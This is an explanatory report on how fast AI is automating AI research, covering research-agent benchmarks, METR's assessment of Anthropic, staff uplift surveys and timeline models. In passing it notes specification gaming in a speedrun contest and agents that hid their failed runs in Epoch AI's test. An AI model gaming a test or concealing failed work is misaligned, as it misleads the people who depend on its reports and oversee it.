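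Other results make the first explanation more plausible. In July 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reported a contest to train a small image-recognition system as fast as possible. Fable 5 beat the existing record, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. The organisers ran each solution 200 times, so a lucky run couldn't have decided the outcome. The problem had a very clear target, and Fable 5 set its record a few months before it scored 2% at Epoch.

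Agents do worse when they have to set more of the target themselves. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* covers a November 2026 benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems that required agents to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target in the 12 hours they had. Outside AI research, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Kinniment and colleagues likewise reported that models' designs for new AI tests were passable but unhelpful.

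Models are also weak at the related skill of judging other people's ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, which limits how often a model could agree with them.

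In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of poor taste than it looks, because a model would lose marks for proposing something better than what researchers went on to do.

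### How much a failed test rules out

A failure shows only what particular models couldn't do in a particular set-up, and these models go out of date fast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, even a four-month gap between choosing a model and publishing the results covers more than one doubling. Rerunning a test on newer models is also hard, as Epoch found when the newer models turned out to know the answer. Each new round needs research that hasn't yet reached the training data. P-Zero keeps its problems secret for this reason, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to repeat the two-paper test regularly with fresh papers.

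The newest models still show some limits in tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on a range of Epoch's own work, from graphic design to planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six models, including the two in the title, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The work tested covers much more than research, but the results make it harder to blame the earlier failures on old models.

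The compute budgets are tiny by an AI company's standards. TasteVal allows 40 hours on one high-end chip per problem, which is enough to compare small experiments but not to find out whether an idea still works in a large training run. Much of a senior researcher's value lies in predicting whether it will, and none of these tests measures that skill. Success at small scale could therefore overstate how close AI is to replacing a senior researcher.

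An AI that fails to run a whole project may still contribute a lot to research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI research might speed up a great deal without agents that can handle open-ended questions. Their agent's engineering would have been valuable to a scientist who told it which approach to pursue and when to start again. A company with an Automated Coder but no Superhuman AI Researcher would be in roughly that scientist's position. How much faster it would progress depends on how long its scientists spend waiting for code, which an outside test of two papers can't measure.

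Outsiders may be testing less capable models than the ones AI companies use themselves. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's strongest models, and they note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This limit may have contributed to Fable 5's 2% result at Epoch. Anthropic's own researchers don't necessarily work under the same limits.

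## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies hold evidence that outsiders can't collect, such as scores for unreleased models and figures on their staff and computing power, and they publish little of it. The fullest outside examination so far took place between August and October 2026, when Anthropic let METR go through its records. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

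### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees about 15 times and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they reviewed, which also includes measurements from both main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts of how a future model would score.

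METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but still gave METR more access than it expected. METR didn't try the unreleased models or ask to, so its conclusions about them depend on scores from Anthropic and on what Anthropic's employees told it.

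METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also reported that, midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

### Twice the old pace

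Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or language model can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

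The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also requires an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. If a benchmark has many questions of nearly equal difficulty, a slightly better model may solve most of them, and a small improvement will look like a leap unless the index corrects for it. Across different analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

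Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which is below the main interval. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's early figures may understate how fast it was already improving, which would make its recent pace look more exceptional than it is and mean the 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the wider comparison is misleading and the 1.9 is roughly right.

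Another possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped only once. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could suggest a single step up, when the Mythos model arrived, in an otherwise unchanged trend. A company could produce such a step by training an unusually large model, after which progress might return to its old rate. The unreleased models make this explanation less plausible because they continue along the steeper line. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card (the report published alongside a model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

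The result was higher than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that METR read its own expectations into ambiguous data. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

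Anthropic staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues had often skipped experiments that would take a day or more to code, and that they test many more ideas now that AI helps.

In that second account, AI does the coding while people keep control of the research. METR likewise understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. This fits the controlled tests, in which agents were much better at engineering than at choosing research directions. Progress at a company may therefore have doubled even though its AI is still well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

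*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

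So readers can see the index, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but must take METR's word that the other evidence supports a figure of about two. The index alone can't distinguish a modest acceleration from a doubling. METR has a good record of publishing results unwelcome to both optimists and pessimists, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team didn't fully agree. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

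Anthropic's public and private statements can be compared on one point, how much AI speeds up research. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace of research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at about a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

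METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

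In this case Anthropic's public wording understated its progress, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate. So outsiders can't correct for hype by discounting a company's statements about AI research by a fixed amount.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra didn't take part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

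The calculation starts from *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose better software used to supply a share x of the growth in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the contributions add up), and more computing power supplied the rest. If growth in computing power stays the same, and software progress becomes s times as fast, then doubling the total requires:

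(1 − x) + s·x = 2, so s = 1 + 1/x

Software now has to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra considers a range of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a researcher who thinks and codes three times as fast will spend more time waiting for chips. Cotra uses a simple economic formula, a Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

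software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling software progress takes a 4x uplift in labour, and tripling it takes a 9x uplift.

Diminishing returns then raise the uplift needed. A company that makes two and a half years of software progress in one year uses up two and a half years' worth of the easier ideas but hires only one year's worth of new staff. AI has to make up the difference, which grows the longer the fast pace lasts. Since Anthropic has already been moving fast for several months, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10x, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

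A 10x uplift here is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people can't do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. They would read, talk, think and code ten times as fast.

The answer depends heavily on the pace assumed at the start. For a pace m times the old one, the formula becomes s = 1 + (m − 1)/x. The table applies it to other figures from METR's assessment, with software supplying between half and two thirds of earlier progress and before any allowance for diminishing returns:

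| Pace of progress compared with before | Software progress needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (a low figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 1.5–1.6x | 2.1–2.6x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x |
| 1.8x (a doubling, with 80% of the gain due to AI) | 2.2–2.6x | 4.8–6.8x |
| 2x (METR's main conclusion) | 2.5–3x | 6.3–9x |
| 3x (a high figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 4–5x | 16–25x |

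The weight given to labour matters about as much. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of only 4x to 5x if labour counted for two thirds of research output instead of half, and 16x to 27x if it counted for a third.

Cotra's 10x is safer to read as a consequence of METR's conclusion than as a measurement. If Anthropic's researchers are working nowhere near ten times as fast, that is a reason to doubt either that AI has doubled the company's progress or that the formula is right.

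### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic has repeatedly asked some of its employees how much AI helps them. The LessWrong user wunan noted that heavy users in one Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 employees gave answers from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of about 2.5x. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4x. By October, staff reported in informal Slack polls that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

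Cotra finds that the 12x from the polls matches the calculated 10x surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees had voted with emoji reactions. The match also depends on starting the calculation from a doubled pace. Starting from the 1.4x that METR found across all developers would give about 3x, and the polls would then look far too high.

There is good reason to think such answers are generally too high. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

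People who have just started using a better model also tend to think of the jobs it sped up most. A researcher who spends four hours of a 40-hour week in meetings that AI doesn't shorten can get an uplift of at most 10x, because the same week's work would still take four hours even if AI did everything else instantly. A true 12x uplift would require AI to have shortened almost everything the researcher does.

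AI may also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. When coding was slow, a team ran only its most promising experiments. If AI lets it run ten times as many, most of the extra ones will be ideas it previously thought weren't worth trying. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. They estimated the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

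Even accurate individual answers wouldn't show how fast the whole company is moving, since all the teams may be waiting for the same chips. A company can ease this limit by buying more chips or designing smaller experiments, but it takes time to reorganise research around a tool that changes every few months.

Anthropic's leadership has at times given a much lower figure than its staff. In a podcast interview in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by 15–20% in total, up from about 5% six months earlier. Opus 4.6 came out that same month, and the mean estimate in its staff survey was 2.5x. Both could be honest answers if employees were describing the tasks they gave to AI and Amodei was describing the company's whole output.

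The rise in staff's estimates of their uplift is harder to dismiss than the size of any one estimate. If staff had always overstated their uplift by the same proportion, a move from 2.5x to 12x within the year would still mean it had grown almost fivefold. But Anthropic didn't ask the same people the same question each time, and a Slack poll may attract the most enthusiastic staff, so some of the rise probably comes from the change of method.

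### Counting code and tasks

Anthropic also has records that don't depend on anyone's impressions. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) modeled what an eightfold increase in merged code would mean for research. If a line of code is as useful as it used to be, all of Kwa's economic models put researcher uplift from coding agents above 2x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

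A simplified version shows why the answer is far below eight. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, combined the way Cotra's formula combines labour and computing power. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold and output only doubles. The result depends on how wordy AI-written code is, which the line count doesn't measure.

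In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a more direct measurement, a chart that sorts its research and development tasks by how far AI has automated them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the chart alongside measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic says outside evaluators embedded at the company will monitor these figures. METR's assessment didn't verify the computing power figure.

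In November 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the automation trend. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. The tests of AI as a researcher suggest they will be harder, since AI is worst at choosing questions and recognising when an approach has failed, and these are likely to be among the last tasks left.

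The share of tasks that AI does is also a poor guide to speed. If AI handled 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Moving from 90% to 95% would double that speed, although it would look like a small step on a chart of shares. Most of the acceleration would come as the share approached 100%, where a small error in measuring it would change the estimated speed the most.

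### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. This carries real weight against METR's result, because the company has access to its own strongest models and plenty of staff who could use them.

But the report came from the company itself, while METR examined Anthropic from the outside. Differences in how the two measured progress could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also have been further ahead in using AI for research.

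A steady pace also doesn't prove that AI contributes little. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra's calculation assumes, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady, so AI could be responsible for much of that progress.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are harder to connect to research speed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of *pretraining loss* going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers often express loss as *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over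 time at both companies.

Unlike AECI, loss doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company includes. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining, such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore make much faster progress on those skills while its loss curve stayed on its old trend. Loss also falls when a company trains on more chips, so a steeper curve wouldn't show that AI was doing more of the research. Separating the two causes requires estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

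## Mathematical models of the date

Forecasters use mathematical models to turn measurements such as a 27-hour time horizon or a 4x uplift into a date. Each model assumes a rate of growth and a level that counts as automation. The simplest model in use has three numbers and fits on one line, while the AI Futures Project's main model has 33 parameters.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published what they consider the best simple model of when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. Its inputs are today's coding uplift, the rate at which uplift grows, and the uplift a company with an AC would have.

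The model assumes that uplift *minus 1* grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. At 1.5x, AI adds half as much again to what engineers get done. One doubling later it adds as much as they produce alone, so uplift is 2x. The next two doublings bring it to 3x and 5x. The time left is

months to AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at AC, and D is the number of months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median values were 2x today, 20x at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

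Changing one value at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

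The uplift values of 1.04x and 1.2x come from METR's second trial of developers, and the 4x value comes from Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026. Varying today's uplift across this plausible range moves the date by more than two and a half years. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds only four months.

The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

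If staff exaggerated equally in both surveys, the doubling time wouldn't change, but the surveys differed. The first figure is a median among some of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

A commenter on the post asked why a large speed-up would ever make a company willing to dismiss its engineers. If AI can't do one essential step, a company without engineers produces nothing, however fast it does everything else. An uplift of 20x means that very little human work is left, but that work could still be essential.

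### Kwa's eight-parameter model

This leftover human work is central to a model that Kwa published in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* divides AI research into many tasks. AI does a fraction f of them so fast that their time is negligible, and people do the rest. It follows that

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

which engineers know as Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo's 20x therefore corresponds to 95% automation, and 99% would make the work 100 times as fast. Kwa deliberately assumed that AI never reaches 100%, so the model gives a date for 99%.

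The automated fraction depends on how capable AI is:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute of an AI that can do half of the work, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. If 1/v is 3, each 20-fold increase in effective compute raises the share of the work AI can do, from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%.

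Two more equations describe the research:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

R is research output and L is the number of human researchers. Dividing L by 1 − f represents researchers becoming more productive as AI takes over more tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much output rises with labour and with computing power. In the feedback loop, better software raises f, which raises R, which improves the software faster.

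β is the brake on the loop, because it measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, software that is 100 times as efficient takes 10 times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, it takes 100 times as much.

Kwa took the parameter ranges from other models and from informally asking people. Kwa assumes that in January 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI was doing between a quarter and half of the work. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the workforce doubles every year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

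A rough check by hand with these numbers gives a date of mid-2031. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so a 20-fold step takes about 14 months, and the 4.6 steps from 50% to 99% take nearly five and a half years. Kwa's simulations have a later median, 2032, because most of them start below 50% and the supply of chips and people grows more slowly after 2029, although automation speeds up their later years.

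Only two parameters, β and v, change the date much. A β of 0.9 still gives a date of about 2034. Slow automation alone delays it to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. A date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation, a deliberate slowdown, or what Kwa calls "hitting a wall". Hitting a wall means that growth in chips and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn money into better models.

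Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless one of these things happened. This claim is stronger than the model can support. The model's ranges are educated guesses, and Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the project, puts little weight on the exact dates. The model also can't be tested against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. And it puts research taste in the same pool of tasks as coding. If the last 1% of the work is deciding which experiments to run, a company could automate 99% of the work and still be some way from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

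Kwa's model may also predict automation too late. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast would mean 90% automation by this autumn. Even with the model's most favourable settings, AI that did half of the work in January 2026 would take about 15 months, until spring 2027, to reach 90% at the model's initial growth rate. Either Cotra's figure is too high or Kwa's ranges leave out what has been happening at Anthropic.

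### Coding, taste and the loop

The AI Futures Model models coding and research taste separately, which lets it simulate takeoff as well as the timeline. Each run of the simulation uses a value drawn from the range chosen for each parameter, and the forecast is the spread of results across many runs.

In the first stage, which lasts until the AC arrives, the simulation adds up chips, human labour and AI labour, works out how fast software improves, and updates effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, and the AC arrives once AI can do all of it. The model's automation curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so it crosses 100% at a definite point. METR's note calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the ceiling has to be above 100%. If the curve only approached 100%, there would always be some work that only people could do, and the AC would never arrive.

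Faster coding matters less and less after that, because experiments have to wait for chips. Progress in the second stage comes from research taste, which the model measures as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland both assume that the best researcher gets about four times as much as the median one. In August 2026, after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of taste, Lifland raised his figure from 3.7 and made AI's taste improve about a tenth faster. The SAR arrives sooner if the AC already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, or if the company has plenty of chips for experiments.

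The third stage starts when AI has replaced the human researchers, and its speed depends on whether experiments become more valuable faster than progress becomes harder. Suppose that the next doubling of AI's capabilities takes three times as much research as the last one, but the last one also made every experiment four times as valuable. The next doubling then takes three quarters as long, and if the pattern holds, the one after that is faster still. If experiments had become only twice as valuable, the next doubling would take one and a half times as long, and progress would stop accelerating until the company got more chips. The AI Futures Project calls the first case a *taste-only singularity*, because it needs neither more chips nor better coding.

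In August, the AI Futures Project made two corrections to its forecasting model that led to later dates or slower takeoffs. The earlier version assumed that a better algorithm would improve AI immediately, but a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits. Simulating the training run made very fast takeoffs less likely. The earlier version also assumed that people would have made progress just as fast without AI. Because AI was already helping, the forecast counted some of that help twice, once in the recent trend and again as a speed-up on top of it.

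An omission works in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and manufacturing chips, which would shorten the longest takeoffs.

### Three ways to set the target

Nobody knows how much effective compute an AC needs, so the model has to estimate it from something measurable. The original version used METR's time horizons. An author picked the horizon an AC would have, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach it.

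Small changes of opinion about the required horizon move the date a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one. On a steady trend with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the lower requirement alone brings the AC forward by seven months.

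The August version added two other anchors. One is coding uplift, which the three-number model also uses, but that model takes the uplift at AC as an input. The full model instead takes today's uplift and its growth rate, uses them to fix the shape of the automation curve, and calculates where the curve reaches 100%. The August version gives this method the most weight, on the grounds that the uplift of an AC is less uncertain than its time horizon.

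The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. If a company with an AC would earn ten times today's revenue, the AC is 15 points, or about a year, away, and if it would earn a hundred times as much, the AC is about two years away. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also rises when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or improves its profit margins. The authors expected growth to slow and set their current rate at five to seven times a year instead of ten.

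All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. A sceptic might expect some agreement even if all three were wrong, because the same people chose the values for each anchor, and each anchor runs through the same model with the same assumptions about chips and staff. The people choosing the values tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model produced before setting uplift values.

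Kokotajlo also did a much cruder check by stretching the timeline of *AI 2027*, in which full coding automation comes 21 months after publication. If the real world moves at 75% of the story's speed, those 21 months become 28, and the AC arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

### One parameter, 2028 or 2049

The time-horizon anchor's sensitivity to one parameter is a more serious weakness than the choice of target. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. According to METR's note, changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

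A small difference has this effect because it compounds. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months |
| the same time | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 229 months |

After two or three doublings, the rows are still within a few months of each other, and METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish them. After 20 doublings, the top and bottom rows are 16 years apart.

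In the top row, the total never exceeds 40 months however many doublings the AC requires, because the steps shrink so fast. The AI Futures Project defends a curve like this by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. No finite horizon could describe such a system, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. The argument seems right about the end of the curve, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. The trend could follow a straight exponential for ten more doublings first.

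The recent shortening of METR's doubling time doesn't settle this either. Horizons could be doubling faster because each doubling has become easier, or because companies are adding chips and AI is helping with the research while each doubling remains just as hard. Only the first explanation implies that the horizon is heading for infinity.

### Slower growth in chips and data

A late date in one of these models tends to become even later, because the inputs to AI research can't keep growing at their current rates. Companies may run into limits on chip production, energy, investment or hiring. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and staff to slow.

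If effective compute must grow a thousandfold to reach the level an AI needs, that takes 2.7 years at 13-fold annual growth and 6.3 years at threefold growth. An AC that requires slightly more effective compute than companies can reach before growth slows could therefore arrive several years after one that requires slightly less. This probably explains part of the gap between 2028 and 2049.

A shortage of training data could cause a delay that the models don't capture. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. That is plausible for coding, where a company can generate millions of problems and have a computer check the answers. It is less plausible for research, because there is no obvious source for a million examples of good six-month projects. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, especially if AI-generated data turns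 out to be a poor substitute.

Halstead suggested that AI may become technically skilled faster than it becomes trustworthy, which could be another bottleneck. Today's uplift already reflects the effort of checking work by agents that hide their failed runs, as some did in Epoch AI's test. But if honesty and judgment improve more slowly than skill, the lack of them could limit uplift more in future than it does now.

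### titotal's critique

Most of these arguments about curves began with the original *AI 2027* timelines model. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's code and methods. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality.

The time-horizon part of the model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a co-author thought a month and a half would be enough. Each gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and about a 40% chance that it would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

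titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. To see the problem, suppose that the first doubling takes five months. On the exponential curve, AI reaches a horizon of a month and a half (counted in working time) after 50 months and a horizon of ten years after 81. On the superexponential curve, it takes 33 and 41 months, so a disagreement about the target that was worth two and a half years is now worth eight months.

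The superexponential forecast also depends little on how capable AI is today. If AI could now handle only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the superexponential forecast for the ten-year horizon would move by only four months, compared with 30 months for the exponential one. The superexponential result therefore comes mostly from the choice of curve. titotal also drew another superexponential curve that fitted METR's data just as closely. One of the two curves gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

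There were also narrower complaints. The model treated the 15-minute starting horizon as exactly known, although METR's chart had wide error bars. A separate step, which allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, made the dates much earlier. The published description didn't match the code in places, and the model had been tested very little against real data.

Lifland read a draft of the critique, agreed with some of it and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. The modellers argue that without a model they would have to combine dozens of considerations in their heads, where nobody could inspect them. The AI Futures Project says openly that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses, and its website lets readers substitute their own. This addresses the charge of false precision fairly well, but not the point about curves, because a reader can get almost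 any date by changing the crucial parameter.

The group replaced the model in December 2025. With median parameters, the old version predicted the Superhuman Coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted it in 2032. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, which was one of the steps titotal had questioned.

### Keeping the runs that match METR's estimate

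METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic tested that estimate. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Fewer than 4% of the August model's runs had reached 1.7x by then, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three authors'.

The group also reran the *AI 2027* scenario in its current model to see when the scenario would have reached that speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, puts this at about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies. The rerun was necessary because the scenario states its speed-ups for algorithms only. An early one is 1.5x, so a week with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. If algorithms supply between half and two thirds of overall progress, the models themselves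 improve only about 1.25x to 1.33x as fast.

Lifland and colleagues then left the model unchanged and discarded every run that didn't match. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs remained. Among the remaining runs, the median date for a SAR is February 2027.

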